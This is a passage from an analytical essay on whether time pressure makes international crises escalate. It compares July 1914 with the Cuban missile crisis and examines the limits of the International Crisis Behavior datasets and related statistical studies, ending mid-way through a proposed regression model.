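
Extra time might also help governments read each other's moves. Holsti, Brody and North (1964), in *Measuring Affect and Action in Inter National Reaction Models*, analysed the Cuban crisis in a way that allowed comparison with others, including 1914. They used a version of their four-step model of an exchange that separates what a state says from what it does:

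S → r → s → R

For example, Russia mobilised part of its army on 29 July 1914 to deter Austria-Hungary (S, the action). German leaders saw this as a serious threat to themselves (r, the perception), declared that they would respond in kind (s, the stated intention), and ordered general mobilisation three days later (R, the response). If the four parts match in intensity, each side is responding in proportion to the other's actions. A mismatch between parts shows where the exchange became disproportionate.

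*Violencia y hostilidad* (Holsti, Brody and North, 2021), a Spanish version of their work from the 1960s, reports more than 5,000 perceptions from the 1914 documents, 986 of them about hostility between the two alliances. Coders rated the intensity of each perception on a scale from 1 to 9. Average hostility rose from 3.46 at the end of June to 6.42 on 3–4 August for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and from 3.67 to 6.10 for Russia, France and Britain. Across the 24 observations, two alliances in each of twelve periods, hostility had a correlation of 0.64 with the violence of the states' actions, which was stronger than the correlation for friendship, frustration, satisfaction or the wish to change the status quo.

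The 1914 data contained little about how an exchange of threats can wind down, which was one reason to study Cuba. The 1964 article found that both sides in the missile crisis perceived each other's actions rather accurately and responded at an appropriate level. When one side tried to delay or reverse the escalation, the other generally recognised this and did the same.

This finding fits the idea that governments with more time misread each other less, but it doesn't test that idea, because the model doesn't measure time. Two governments watching ships approach a blockade line may simply have had an easier job than five great powers interpreting each other's mobilisations. The documents the researchers could have coded also left out some of the most dangerous events of 1962. For instance, it became known only in the 1990s that a Soviet submarine crew had nearly used a nuclear torpedo.

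In a 1972 chapter, *Time, Alternatives, and Communications*, Holsti compared the two crises on the three questions he had asked about 1914. The record shows a clear difference in alternatives. Leaders in 1914 had felt their choices disappearing, while Kennedy's group started with two options, found a third within a day, and chose one that Kennedy later said permitted other steps if it failed. But that difference could be due to how the group worked as easily as to how much time it had.

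Winter found a different contrast between 1914 and 1962 by studying power motive imagery, meaning themes of influencing, controlling or making a strong impression on others. American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban crisis showed none of the one-sided exaggeration found in British and German reports of 1914. If such exaggeration makes a tense exchange escalate, the 1962 crisis may have ended well because each side had a less distorted picture of the other.

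Other measurements fit this account. *War Motives*, a set of charts from the University of Michigan, scores government-to-government messages by adding points for power imagery and subtracting them for affiliation imagery, which concerns friendly relations. The score for messages between Britain and Germany rose from −8.33 early in the 1914 crisis to 3.33 late in it. The score for messages between the United States and the Soviet Union fell from 10.67 to −10.50 during the 1962 crisis. The 1962 messages became less threatening as time ran out, whereas one would expect the opposite if time pressure made leaders more aggressive. In a supporting experiment, Langner and Winter gave people a diplomatic letter to answer, and the motives and concessions in the letter affected the replies.

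Jason Quinn and Laurel Stone criticize this method in *Prophesying War*, their review in Inference of a book by Winter. They argue that a report of a speech is shorter than the speech, so it packs the same power imagery into fewer words and looks more threatening. Winter replied in Inference that coders count themes rather than words and can easily reach 90 per cent agreement, but this doesn't really answer the point about length. Still, condensing is a poor explanation for the 1914 result, because it should have made both sides look more threatening, and newspapers condensed speeches in 1962 too.

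A bigger problem is that Winter's evidence on distortion in 1962 comes from newspapers, whose reporters didn't know about the secret exchanges. The charts in *Motive distortion* also treat the Cuban crisis as one period between a "before" and an "after", so they can't show whether distortion changed as the deadline approached. And more time to read an opponent's statements might reduce distortion. If so, Winter's explanation and the time explanation would both be partly right.

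### What else was different?

Kennedy said his advisers kept changing their minds because every option had serious disadvantages and might escalate into nuclear war. Leaders in 1914 had no nuclear war to fear. Glaeser describes an American war plan with about 3,500 nuclear weapons, and planners expected hundreds of millions of deaths in the first months of a general war. Leaders facing that many deaths might have hesitated even with three days to decide. An extra month might not have stopped the leaders of 1914 from going to war.

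The two crises also differed in structure. Kennedy and Khrushchev could settle the matter largely between themselves, whereas a settlement in late July 1914 needed several governments to agree, and one of them had already gone to war. American conventional forces were far superior in the Caribbean, so the United States risked less by waiting than Germany believed it did in 1914. With only two crises and this many differences, the comparison can't show whether the outcomes differed because of time, nuclear fear or something else.

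### The most hurried day

Kennedy had little time on 27 October but did not turn to force, which counts against the idea that short time pushes leaders towards it. Military advisers urged him to bomb at least the site that had shot down the U-2, and he chose not to. He traded the missiles in Turkey even though most of his advisers opposed it. He also still had time to word his letter to Khrushchev carefully that day. It went through three drafts before the final version, according to the charts in *War Motives*. Khrushchev gave way the next morning.

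This is decent evidence against the claim that time pressure reliably produces escalation, but it doesn't show that time pressure produces peace. Khrushchev had been planning a withdrawal since 25 October, before the pressure peaked. By then, Kennedy had benefited from a week of discussion and had left Khrushchev a way to retreat. George also notes that nobody knows whether Kennedy would have ordered an air strike if the ultimatum had failed.

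The greater danger that Saturday came from people far from either capital, and much of it from slow or broken communication. The Soviet commander in Cuba had ordered his forces not to fire on aircraft without his approval. He was ill and his deputies couldn't reach him, so they shot down the U-2 on their own judgement after a sleepless night waiting for an invasion. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on its way back from the North Pole. Soviet fighters went after it, and the American fighters that came to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

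That evening the submarine B-59 came close to using a nuclear torpedo. It had spent days underwater avoiding the US Navy. Its batteries were nearly flat, and crew members were fainting from the heat. American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The United States had sent Moscow an explanation of this signal, but it almost certainly never reached the submarine, and the crew took the explosions for an attack. When B-59 did surface, an American plane fired its machine guns, by the crew's account. The captain ordered a dive and told his men to ready the torpedo. The chief of staff of the submarine group, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it.

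The captain couldn't check what was happening, and another six hours underwater would have left him no better informed and more exhausted. A faster and more reliable link to Moscow might have helped him a great deal, so the case for giving leaders more time doesn't extend to slowing down everything in a crisis.

### A reading in which time is secondary

Glaeser, a sociologist, thinks such incidents are a predictable result of how armed forces work. Soldiers in barracks mostly follow routines set from above. Once they deploy and expect a war, they pay more attention to local commanders, the enemy in front of them and their own survival, so central control weakens. Each leader saw some of this on his own side, yet assumed the other leader was still in full control. Many of Kennedy's advisers therefore saw the loss of the U-2 as a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin.

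Glaeser finds a second source of danger in American elections. Both parties had competed for years to sound tougher on communism, and the Republicans had made Cuba an issue in that November's congressional elections. McNamara told his colleagues that the missiles were a domestic political problem rather than a military one. On the eve of the blockade, President Kennedy and his brother agreed that the president would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing. ExComm never seriously considered living with the missiles. An extra week would probably not have changed that, because voters' expectations would have been the same. Glaeser thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have called for an invasion if Khrushchev had held out.

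That last claim is hard to test, and Kennedy did escape some of the pressure, if only by keeping the Turkish trade secret. But the argument about control is persuasive, and if it is right, the value of extra time depends on what the armed forces are doing meanwhile. In the first week, Kennedy's advisers could change their minds at little risk because the Soviets did not know about the discussion. From 24 October American forces were one step short of readiness for general war, and by 26 October Soviet troops in Cuba thought an invasion was imminent. Each further day of bargaining then added to the risk that someone like the captain of B-59 would fire.

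In Glaeser's account, short response times matter mainly because of how governments prepare for them. When a missile attack would leave only minutes to respond, governments have a strong reason to give local commanders in advance the means to fire. Soviet submarines left port in 1962 with nuclear torpedoes aboard because Moscow might be unable to reach them later. By the time Kennedy and Khrushchev were negotiating carefully, local commanders already had the ability to start a nuclear exchange.

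## What does the International Crisis Behavior dataset record about decision time?

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset makes it possible to compare hundreds of crises rather than only two. It records how many days each government took to respond, but not how many days it had to respond, which is what the argument about time pressure depends on.

### Five hundred crises

The political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded the International Crisis Behavior Project in 1975. According to its *Project Info* page, scholars then had little systematic knowledge of crises outside Europe or in weak states. One of the project's stated aims was to test hypotheses about how the stress of a crisis affects leaders' choices.

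Version 16, the current release from the International Crisis Behavior Project, covers 1918 to 2021. It contains 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors, which are states whose leaders believed they were in a crisis. One file has a row for each crisis, and another has a row for each state in each crisis. The Cuban missile crisis, for instance, has one row in the first file and three in the second, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba.

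The dataset starts after the First World War, so it excludes July 1914. Iakhnis and James (2019) explain in *Near crises in world politics* that the project studies what leaders perceived, which is much more feasible for the years after that war. An advantage of the late start is that if fast crises in the dataset do turn out worse, July 1914 can't account for the pattern.

The project also revises its old cases. Version 16 includes changes from a systematic review of earlier coding. In 2003, the project told users to delete all previous versions because corrections had substantially changed some cases. Results based on older versions may therefore differ from results based on the current one.

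### Every leader in the data had a deadline

Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, the codebook for an earlier edition, include a state only if its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. (For crises that break out during a war, an adverse change in the military balance replaces the last condition.)

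So the leaders of all 1,131 crisis actors thought their time was limited, which means researchers can't use these cases to test whether crises with a time limit escalate more than crises without one.

That would matter less if the dataset recorded how tight each time limit was, because researchers could then compare crises with short limits to crises with long ones. The limits probably vary a great deal, since "finite" covers a wide range. The data include all three events that Hermann's stricter definition left out, even the Berlin confrontation of 1961 with its six-month ultimatum.

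Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for time pressure. None of the 80 actor-level variables in the 2003 codebook rates it. Coders come closest when they date the end of a crisis, which they place at the point where leaders' perceptions of threat, time pressure and likely war declined towards normal. They thus date the start and end of a period in which leaders felt pressed, without rating how pressed they felt.

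The 2003 edition of the dataset had 169 variables across its two files, and the current total is more than 200, according to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Welcome to the ICB Data Viewer* page. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007) lists 15 additions on mediation. The 2003 codebook doesn't show whether a variable on time pressure was added later. Such a variable could only separate degrees of pressure among leaders who all thought their time was limited.

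The condition about hostilities could also hide an effect of time pressure on violence, because the dataset leaves out disputes in which leaders never came to expect fighting. Suppose leaders are badly short of time in 100 disputes and have plenty in another 100. If 60 of the hurried disputes and 20 of the unhurried ones become crises, and half the crises in each group turn violent, then 30 hurried disputes and 10 unhurried ones end in violence. The risk of violence is three times as high in the hurried disputes, but someone who looks only at crises will find the same rate in both groups, 50 per cent.

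A state that sets an ultimatum may itself feel neither threat nor time pressure, in which case the dataset doesn't count it as a crisis actor. According to the project, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999) identified 109 such one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one state perceived a crisis and its adversary didn't. They found that states behaved significantly differently in these crises than in two-sided ones. The actor-level file is therefore better suited to studying governments under pressure than governments that use deadlines to pressure others.

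### The United States in 1962, as a coder would see it

The table illustrates the variables by applying the 2003 coding rules to the United States in the Cuban missile crisis. The codebook gives the quarantine as the American major response. The other entries in the last column are inferred from the rules and the known dates, so the project's own record may differ.

| Variable | What coders record | United States, 1962 |
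|---|---|---|
| Date of trigger (TRIGDATE) | Day on which leaders perceived the event that set off the crisis | 16 October |
| Major response (MAJRES) | The action that best captures the main thrust of the state's behaviour | The quarantine |
| Date of response (RESPDATE) | Day on which leaders formulated that action, or carried it out if the first date is unknown | 22 October at the latest |
| Trigger to response (TRGRESRA) | Number of days, counting the trigger day as 1 | 7 at most |
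| Trigger to termination (TRGTERRA) | Number of days until leaders' sense of crisis declined towards normal | 13, if it ended on 28 October |
| Size of decision-making unit (SIZEDU) | Political leaders who formulated the response: 1–4, 5–10 or more than 10 | Depends on who counts as a leader |
| Gravity (GRAVTY) | The gravest threat leaders perceived at any time | At least a threat to influence, arguably to existence |
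| Centrality of violence (CENVIO) | How far the state relied on violence: none, minor, important or preeminent | None or minor |
| Intensity of violence (SEVVIO) | None, minor clashes, serious clashes or full-scale war | None or minor clashes |

The dataset measures decision time in the Cuban missile crisis from when Kennedy learned of the missiles, not when the U-2 photographed them, because its rule is based on what leaders perceived. Coders look for that moment in diaries, memoirs and speeches, but for some crises they have had much less evidence. One variable records the sources used for each case, and its lowest category is "chronologies only". Coders can date an invasion from a chronology, but can learn little from it about when a cabinet began to feel short of time.

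The end of the response interval is harder to date. Kennedy announced the quarantine on Monday 22 October, which gives a value of 7. But under the rule, the interval ends when leaders formulated the response, which must have been before the speech. If a coder dates the decision to the weekend, the value falls to 5 or 6. The end of the crisis is also a matter of judgement, because Kennedy's advisers may have still felt threatened after 28 October, until they saw the missiles leave.

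An entry of 7 days for Kennedy would show how long he took to respond but not how long he had available. The entry would be the same if intelligence specialists had told him he had a month instead of about ten days, or if they had told him he had two days and he had missed the deadline.

The dataset also doesn't show how much time the government needed. The recorded size of the decision-making unit is an unreliable guide, even though large groups usually take longer to agree. Coders count only political leaders and leave out officials, military officers and other advisers, but consulting advisers accounted for much of the time Kennedy's group took. That group could also fall into any of the three size categories, depending on how many members of ExComm a coder treats as leaders rather than advisers.

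Gravity also needs care, because coders record the worst threat that leaders perceived at any point in the crisis. The scale distinguishes economic, limited military, political and territorial threats, threats to a state's influence, threats of grave damage and threats to its existence. For the United States, the perceived threat may well have peaked on Saturday 27 October, five days after Kennedy announced the quarantine. A researcher who uses gravity to explain how fast a government responded could be explaining a decision by something that happened after it.

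The violence variables are undated and describe a state's use of force over the whole crisis, so they can't show whether force came before or after the state's response. A separate variable records the violence a state experienced, whether or not it used any. By these measures, the 1962 missile crisis looks like one of the milder crises in the dataset. The violence the United States experienced could include the American U-2 shot down over Cuba, but the violence it used would not. Neither measure would include the near-launch of a nuclear torpedo from the submarine B-59, because nothing was fired.

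Two examples in the codebook show why the amount of violence is a poor guide to the effect of haste. In November 1970 mercenaries invaded Guinea, which fought back and appealed to the United Nations for troops. In March 1939 Hitler told the Czechoslovak president that German troops had occupied one town and were poised all along the border, and Czechoslovakia surrendered, which the codebook classes as inaction. Both governments had very little time, but only Guinea fought, and it did so because it was under attack.

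### Why days are too coarse

Brecher and Wilkenfeld measure response time in whole days and count the day of the trigger as day 1. A reply on the same date therefore scores 1, and a reply on the next date scores 2. For any value n of 2 or more, the true interval lies somewhere in this range:

24 × (n − 2) < hours elapsed < 24 × n

A value of 2 can mean anything from a few minutes to almost two days. The scale can even rank a faster response as slower. A government that learns of an attack at 1 a.m. and responds at 11 p.m. the same day scores 1, although it took 22 hours. A government that learns of an attack at 11.50 p.m. and responds twenty minutes later scores 2.

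This matters little when a researcher compares responses that took a day with responses that took a month, but it makes the data useless for studying very fast decisions. The cut in warning time that Nitze feared, from fifteen minutes to two or three, would not show up in the data, because a response within either limit would normally score 1. The same is true if AI cuts a decision from six hours to six minutes.

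Some values are even less precise because coders who couldn't establish the exact day of a trigger recorded only the month and year, and based the elapsed time on the closest approximation. The data may also contain mistakes. The codebook's example of a response date is China's attack on India along their disputed frontier, which it dates to 23 January 1963, although China's offensives took place in October and November 1962. The error may be limited to this example, but an error of that size in the data would make a quick response look slow.

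### Crises that almost happened

Iakhnis and James built a second dataset, of near crises, that partly addresses the problem of starting too late. In a near crisis, leaders perceive a threat to basic values and finite time to respond, but not a raised chance of fighting. They argue that a raised chance of fighting is the only one of these three conditions that can be absent on its own, because leaders who expect fighting must already perceive a threat and finite time, and without a threat they would have nothing to respond to.

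The near-crisis dataset contains 86 near crises between 1918 and 2015 that never grew into full ones. For each month, two team members independently searched news archives for candidates. The team rejected about half of the candidates at this first stage. After further research, only about a quarter of the rest went straight into the dataset. Coders agreed more than 85 per cent of the time before discussing their differences.

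The total is probably too low. The main ICB dataset has 476 crises for the same years. If both lists were complete, about 85 per cent of all situations with a threat and a time limit would have become crises, which is hard to believe. Iakhnis and James see the small number as a sign that their definition picks out events that could easily have become crises. They also admit that mild events are easy to miss because they attract little press coverage, especially in Africa and in the early years.

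In this incomplete list, violence triggered 22 per cent of the near crises and 46 per cent of the full ones. Any study that links fast responses to violent outcomes has to account for this difference.

Distance might also serve as a very rough proxy for available time, since a neighbour's army can arrive sooner than a distant one. The article's counts show that 321 of 470 full crises, or 68 per cent, involved neighbouring states. Its text instead reports 20 per cent, compared with 38 per cent of near crises, and calls this slightly surprising. The counts reproduce the article's test statistic, so the percentages seem to be wrong. On the corrected figures, neighbours are much more common in full crises than in near crises. That fits the idea that short warning makes leaders expect war, but neighbours also have more to fight about.

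The near-crisis data can't provide a group of leaders with no time limit, because finite time is still a condition for inclusion. The data also follow the ICB codebook, so they measure time in days and don't record how tight the limit was. In August 1950 Bulgaria decreed that its Turkish population must leave within three months, and Iakhnis and James describe Turkey as acting under substantial time pressure. On 25 January 1995 a Norwegian scientific rocket set off an alert in Russia's missile-warning system, which left Russian leaders only minutes to judge whether it was an attack. The dataset also includes that case, with a start date of 25 January and an end date of 26 January.

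## Do faster crises turn violent more often?

Nobody has shown whether faster crises turn violent more often. There doesn't seem to be a large-sample study that treats response time as a main cause of violence. A researcher could compare how violent the ICB cases with fast and slow responses were, but a simple comparison would be misleading. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other causes, especially what the other side did first.

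A time limit alone isn't enough to produce violence. HCSS counts more than 450 international crises since the First World War, and 45 per cent of them involved no violence. If these are the ICB crises, which seems likely given how many there are, leaders in every one thought their time was limited.

### What the large studies tested

According to its *Preface to the E-book*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *A Study of Crisis* (1997) covers 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994, and 895 cases of a single state in crisis. Brecher's theory of crisis stress was hard to test on all 895 cases without a rating of how much time pressure leaders felt. *Multiple Paths to Knowledge*, an overview of the project, groups the project's tests of hypotheses about time pressure, stress and behaviour with its case studies. Case studies can show what leaders felt, but there are too few of them to show how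 often hurried governments turn to force.

In *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process*, Boyer and Trumbore (2000) used the same 895 cases to study when states turn to violence. They compared democracies with other governments using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome. Both behaved much alike in the first stages of a crisis, which Boyer and Trumbore explained by saying that governments were mostly reacting to the act against them that had triggered it. Differences appeared only over the crisis as a whole.

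Time pressure could also explain this result. Governments may behave alike early on because they are all in a hurry, and parliaments and public opinion have no time to influence them. The trigger seems the simpler explanation, but the data don't include a measure of available time, so they can't rule out time pressure.

*Initial Crisis Reaction and Poliheuristic Theory* (DeRouen and Sprecher, 2004) examines a state's first response to a trigger. Poliheuristic theory holds that leaders first use a simple rule to reject some options, then compare the rest more carefully. In the paper's cases from 1918 to 1994, domestic political loss made a violent response less likely and superior military capability made one more likely. The trigger, whether the two states were neighbours, and whether both were democracies also mattered. Enduring rivals were no more likely than other states to respond with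 violence at first.

These results bear on the idea that hurried leaders think in shortcuts, though none of them concerns how quickly leaders decided. If leaders start by rejecting any option that would ruin them politically at home, this shortcut can rule out war as easily as negotiation.

*Putting the numbers to work* (2005), which also draws on ICB cases from 1918 to 1994, found that states were more likely to use violence in long crises than in short ones, which seems to contradict the usual worry about speed. Violent triggers, social unrest, an ethnic dimension and a shared border also went with more violence. But one would expect violent crises to last longer even if length did not make violence more likely, since a war takes longer than an exchange of notes. The length of a crisis is also a poor guide to the speed of decisions within it, as the Berlin blockade showed.

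Interest in speed doesn't seem to have grown since. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) reviews what scholars have learned from the project's data and adds new findings. It has chapters on alliances, forced migration, nuclear weapons, mediation and leaders, among other subjects, but none of its twenty chapter titles mentions decision time, speed or stress. Chapters can cover subjects that their titles leave out, but the list suggests that decision time has not been a central subject for the people who know these data best.

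### The opening moves of 300 crises

The best recent evidence on how crises turn violent comes from *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), which covers 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. In the paper's terms, a challenger makes the first move (the trigger), a defender responds, and the challenger makes a counter-response. The paper classes each move as violent or non-violent and examines what made the second and third moves violent.

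The researchers used a bivariate probit model, which estimates two equations together, one for the defender's response and one for the challenger's counter-response. This allows for unmeasured causes that affect both moves. They expected the effect of a violent or non-violent move to depend on who made it. For instance, restraint might look like a genuine offer of peace from a strong state but invite an attack on a weak one.

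Beardsley and colleagues tested eighteen predictions of this kind and confirmed five. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent trigger without violence if the challenger had high military spending or many alliances. They were also more likely to do so if they had an ally with many other allies, which might not want a reckless partner to drag it into a war. Challengers were more likely to answer restraint with restraint if they had such an ally or a good human rights record. Beardsley and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects but don't give numbers. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one of eighteen false predictions would pass by luck, so at least one of the five confirmed predictions is probably right, but any single one could be a fluke.

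Beardsley and colleagues count stakes as high when a state faces a threat of grave damage or a threat to its existence. In their most surprising result, opponents were less likely to answer non-violence with non-violence when the stakes were high, but they were also less likely to answer violence with violence. The researchers had expected a state with high stakes to get more restraint in return for its own. In 36 crises where the actors perceived little threat, all three opening moves were violent. Many were border clashes that neither side expected to reach its capital. The researchers call this finding speculative and suggest that states hit back more readily when they don't expect a major war to follow.

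If that's right, it counts against any simple theory in which more stress means more violence. A threat to a country's existence should be extremely stressful, yet it seems to have made opponents more careful about returning fire.

The model contains no measure of speed. Beardsley and colleagues acknowledge that psychological reactions to high stakes and limited time probably matter too, but they chose to concentrate on the characteristics of states. The cases they describe show how varied the combinations can be:

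- On 4 October 2002 an American delegation accused North Korea of obtaining technology for nuclear weapons. North Korea responded the next day, without violence, by admitting it.
- On 24 November 2015 a Russian fighter briefly entered Turkish airspace, and Turkey shot it down.
- On 25 September 1992, amid fighting in Abkhazia, Russia announced that it was suspending arms shipments to Georgia. Georgia seized a Russian arms depot later that year.
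- On 12 September 2002 President Bush announced conditions that Iraq had to meet. Iraq let inspectors in, and the United States invaded the following March.

The first two responses were fast and the last two slow, and three of the four were violent. A slow response can therefore be violent, sometimes because a large attack takes months to prepare. But we can't tell which combination of speed and violence is most common from four cases that were picked to illustrate something else.

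### Why fast responses would look dangerous anyway

Suppose someone did the obvious thing and compared fast responses with slow ones. An invented example shows how that could go wrong.

Imagine 200 crises, 100 with violent triggers and 100 with non-violent ones. Governments respond fast to 80 of the violent triggers, because an army is crossing the border, but to only 20 of the non-violent ones. Now assume that speed has no effect on violence, so that governments respond violently to 60 per cent of violent triggers and 20 per cent of non-violent ones whether they respond fast or slowly.

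| Invented crises | Fast responses | Violent among fast | Slow responses | Violent among slow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent trigger | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Non-violent trigger | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

In the bottom row, fast responses are almost twice as likely to be violent as slow ones. The whole difference comes from the trigger: most of the fast responses were to attacks, and giving these governments an extra week would not have prevented any violence.

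Combining the groups can even reverse the relationship between speed and violence. Suppose that, in the same 200 crises, fast responses are less often violent than slow ones after both kinds of trigger. After a violent trigger, 55 per cent of fast responses and 70 per cent of slow ones are violent. After a non-violent trigger, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. Yet in the combined figures, 46 of the 100 fast responses are violent, compared with 30 of the 100 slow ones, so speed looks dangerous even though it reduces violence in this example. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

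The real data probably have the same problem, since violence triggered nearly half of full crises and governments usually have to respond quickly to an attack. A shared border could also cause this problem. To combine the project's findings from 1999 to 2017, James (2019), in *What do we know about crisis, escalation and war?*, had to draw a network of variables leading to war. Any of those variables that also affects how fast a government responds could distort a comparison that leaves it out.

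The distortion can also work in the opposite direction and hide a real danger. A government planning an invasion may need half a year to assemble the troops, so some of the most violent responses on record count as slow. If hurried governments do fight more often, these long-planned attacks could cancel out the difference in the totals.

### Which actions shorten or prolong a crisis?

Most crisis data reduce a confrontation to a few facts, such as the trigger, the main response and the outcome. Researchers need the order of events to study escalation step by step. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass 2024) describes a dataset built for this purpose, called International Crisis Behavior Events (ICBe). Its coders read the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project's written account of each crisis and recorded the moves in order.

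In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) then added ICBeLLM, a second set of codings that a large language model made from the same accounts. They kept only details that at least two experts, or one expert and the model, had reported. Adding these codings raised the number of observations from 9,358 to 15,487, across 475 crises.

The researchers wanted to learn which actions escalate a crisis without deciding the answer in advance. They called an action escalatory if it tended to occur when more of the crisis remained, and de-escalatory if it tended to occur near the end. For each point in a crisis, they gave a statistical model the number of steps since each of 140 kinds of behaviour or detail had last occurred, and had it predict how many steps remained. They tested the model on crises they hadn't used to fit it, then calculated how much each behaviour had raised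 or lowered each prediction.

New military alliances, declarations of war and changes of political leadership were associated with longer crises. Withdrawals, surrenders, mediation and unconditional offers were associated with a crisis ending soon, as were battles and attacks to a lesser degree. Douglass and colleagues think this fits bargaining theories of war, in which both sides learn from fighting who is likely to win, making a settlement easier to reach. They found little support for the classic forms of two older views, that aggressive moves provoke more aggression or that they frighten the other side into backing down.

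In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the model first predicted about ten more steps. Withdrawals and mediation lowered the prediction, the downing of the U-2 raised it again, and the final agreement and withdrawal reduced it to four.

If one country crushes another in a single attack, the crisis may be very short, and this method will tend to count the attack as de-escalatory, even though, in the ordinary sense, the crisis escalated as far as it could. So the result about battles doesn't mean that a government can safely calm a crisis by attacking early.

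The method also measures a crisis's length in steps rather than time. Each step is a sentence in the written account that describes at least one coded event. The median crisis has 13 steps and the longest has 68. One sentence may cover an hour of bombing and the next a month of talks, so a crisis may have few steps only because the project's writers summarised it briefly. The writers also tended to describe mediation at the end of an account, which would make it look like a sign that the crisis was ending even if mediation had started much earlier. Douglass and colleagues say their results are correlations and can't show what caused a crisis to end.

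The closest thing to time pressure in these results is the ultimatum, which usually sets a deadline. Ultimatums were associated with longer crises. This might be because deadlines make crises harder to settle, but ultimatums also tend to come early, alongside accusations and threats, when much of the crisis is still ahead. It would be more useful to test whether two-day ultimatums led to worse outcomes than two-week ones. That might be possible for crises with precise enough dates, because ICBe's coders recorded when actions happened as well as their order.

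### The trouble with counting by the day

Even with good dates, speed is hard to study because sides in a conflict don't wait the same length of time before each reply. In a simple model of such an exchange, each side reacts only to the last blow it received:

next damage = α₀ + α₁ × last damage

Suppose α₀ is 1 and α₁ is 0.5, and the first attack does 10 units of damage. The next attacks then do 6, 4 and 3 units, and the damage per attack settles towards 2, whether the replies come ten minutes or ten days apart. If all four attacks fall on one day, the total for that day is 23 units. Spread over a month, the same attacks look like a low-level dispute. The faster exchange therefore seems more violent in daily totals, even though neither side hit back any harder.

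Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, examined how such irregular waiting affects vector autoregression, a common statistical method that estimates how each side's actions depend on both sides' actions in earlier periods. They simulated two players who followed the rule above, with the same values of α, some random variation, and waits of random length between moves. Each player responded only to the other's last move, but the method wrongly indicated that each action depended on about five earlier periods. It also misestimated the strength of the reaction.

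They use algebra to explain why. When replies come after different waits, the estimate blends the effects for groups of replies with the same wait and adds a term for differences between those groups. That term can be large enough to make a positive effect appear negative, as in the second invented example above. They illustrate the problem with two petrol stations that respond to each other's prices. The managers are sometimes busy and don't notice a change for hours. An economist who records prices four times a day could mistake the resulting delays for a long, complicated pricing strategy.

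Their remedy is to organise the data by action rather than by day. This is hard because the researcher must know whether a side that did nothing on a given day was still preparing its reply or had decided not to reply. In the simulations, a rule that got this right 90 per cent of the time still made the reactions look weaker than they were. Historians of a diplomatic crisis face the same question whenever a government does nothing for a week.

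In a revised version of the paper, Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2026) applied the idea to attacks between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, which the United Nations recorded at five-minute intervals. When they added up the data by day and used the standard method, Israel appeared to keep responding to a single attack for nearly 30 days, yet 99 per cent of violent episodes ended sooner. The distortion seems to have come mainly from actions that lasted several days, such as an incursion or a long barrage of rockets. The researchers found little evidence that deliberate waiting caused it. So the 2025 warning about varied waits, though mathematically sound, may not explain the distortion in the one conflict they examined.

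The Gaza data also give a rare look at very fast exchanges. Klinenberg and colleagues put the average reaction time at about 40 minutes for Israel and 50 for Gazan militants. These figures are probably medians, because Israel took more than a day in 8 per cent of cases, which alone would bring its mean to nearly two hours. Most replies came the same day, and those would all score 1 on the ICB scale.

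Despite that speed, violence ended within the day about half the time, and at least one day of calm followed. The longest unbroken stretch of violence lasted 78 days. Very fast retaliation therefore didn't always lead to a longer fight. But both sides were long-standing enemies with weapons ready and plenty of practice, so they are a poor stand-in for two major powers in an unfamiliar crisis. Every case in the data also starts with an attack, so the data can't show whether haste turns peaceful disputes violent.

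### How often have wars begun by pre-emption?

Another approach is to start from wars and count how many began because one side thought it was about to be attacked. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He judged only three to be pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. He argued that leaders usually hold back because striking first is very damaging politically.

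Three wars out of 67 is under 5 per cent, and even that may be too high. The First World War is a doubtful example if Trachtenberg is right that governments mobilised in 1914 because they already thought war was unavoidable. In the other two cases, leaders feared what would happen if they waited much longer, but they still had time to think. China's leaders argued for about two weeks in October 1950 before sending in their army, and Israel waited about three weeks after Egyptian troops began moving into Sinai.

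Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars is a good reason to doubt that crises often become wars because someone panics and attacks first. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous a strong incentive to strike first would be, because it starts from wars and leaves out the crises that stayed peaceful. If only six crises in the period gave leaders such an incentive, three pre-emptive wars would mean that half of them ended in war. If 300 did, the risk would be 1 per cent. Nobody has a reliable count of those crises, and leaders who understood the danger may have avoided getting into them.

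Van Evera argued instead in *Causes of War* (1999) that the incentive to move first does much of its harm indirectly. States that expect to gain from surprise hide their forces and their grievances, so opponents misjudge them and blunder into wars that no one would class as pre-emptive. This is plausible, but wars caused this way are hard to count.

The size of the wars on Reiter's list also matters. One of the three killed millions of people and drew in most of the great powers, and Holsti's warning that rarity is little comfort in the nuclear age applies here too.

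### What would a better test look like?

The cleanest test would randomly assign leaders more or less time, which is possible only in experiments. For historical crises, the best available option is to measure time pressure directly and compare otherwise similar cases.

Coders would start by using documents to estimate the two quantities that the ICB dataset lacks: how long leaders thought they had for each decision, and how long they needed to check the facts, consult and choose. They would record hours where they could and a range where they couldn't. Ideally, the documents would predate the outcome and the coders wouldn't be told how the crisis ended, because anyone who knows that a war followed will be tempted to see a rush towards it.

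The outcome needs care too. A country that shoots back at an invading army has used violence, but it hasn't necessarily raised the level of conflict. A better measure would be whether its response went beyond what the other side had already done. The analysis could then take this form:

log-odds of escalation = a + bP + cV + d(P × V) + other conditions

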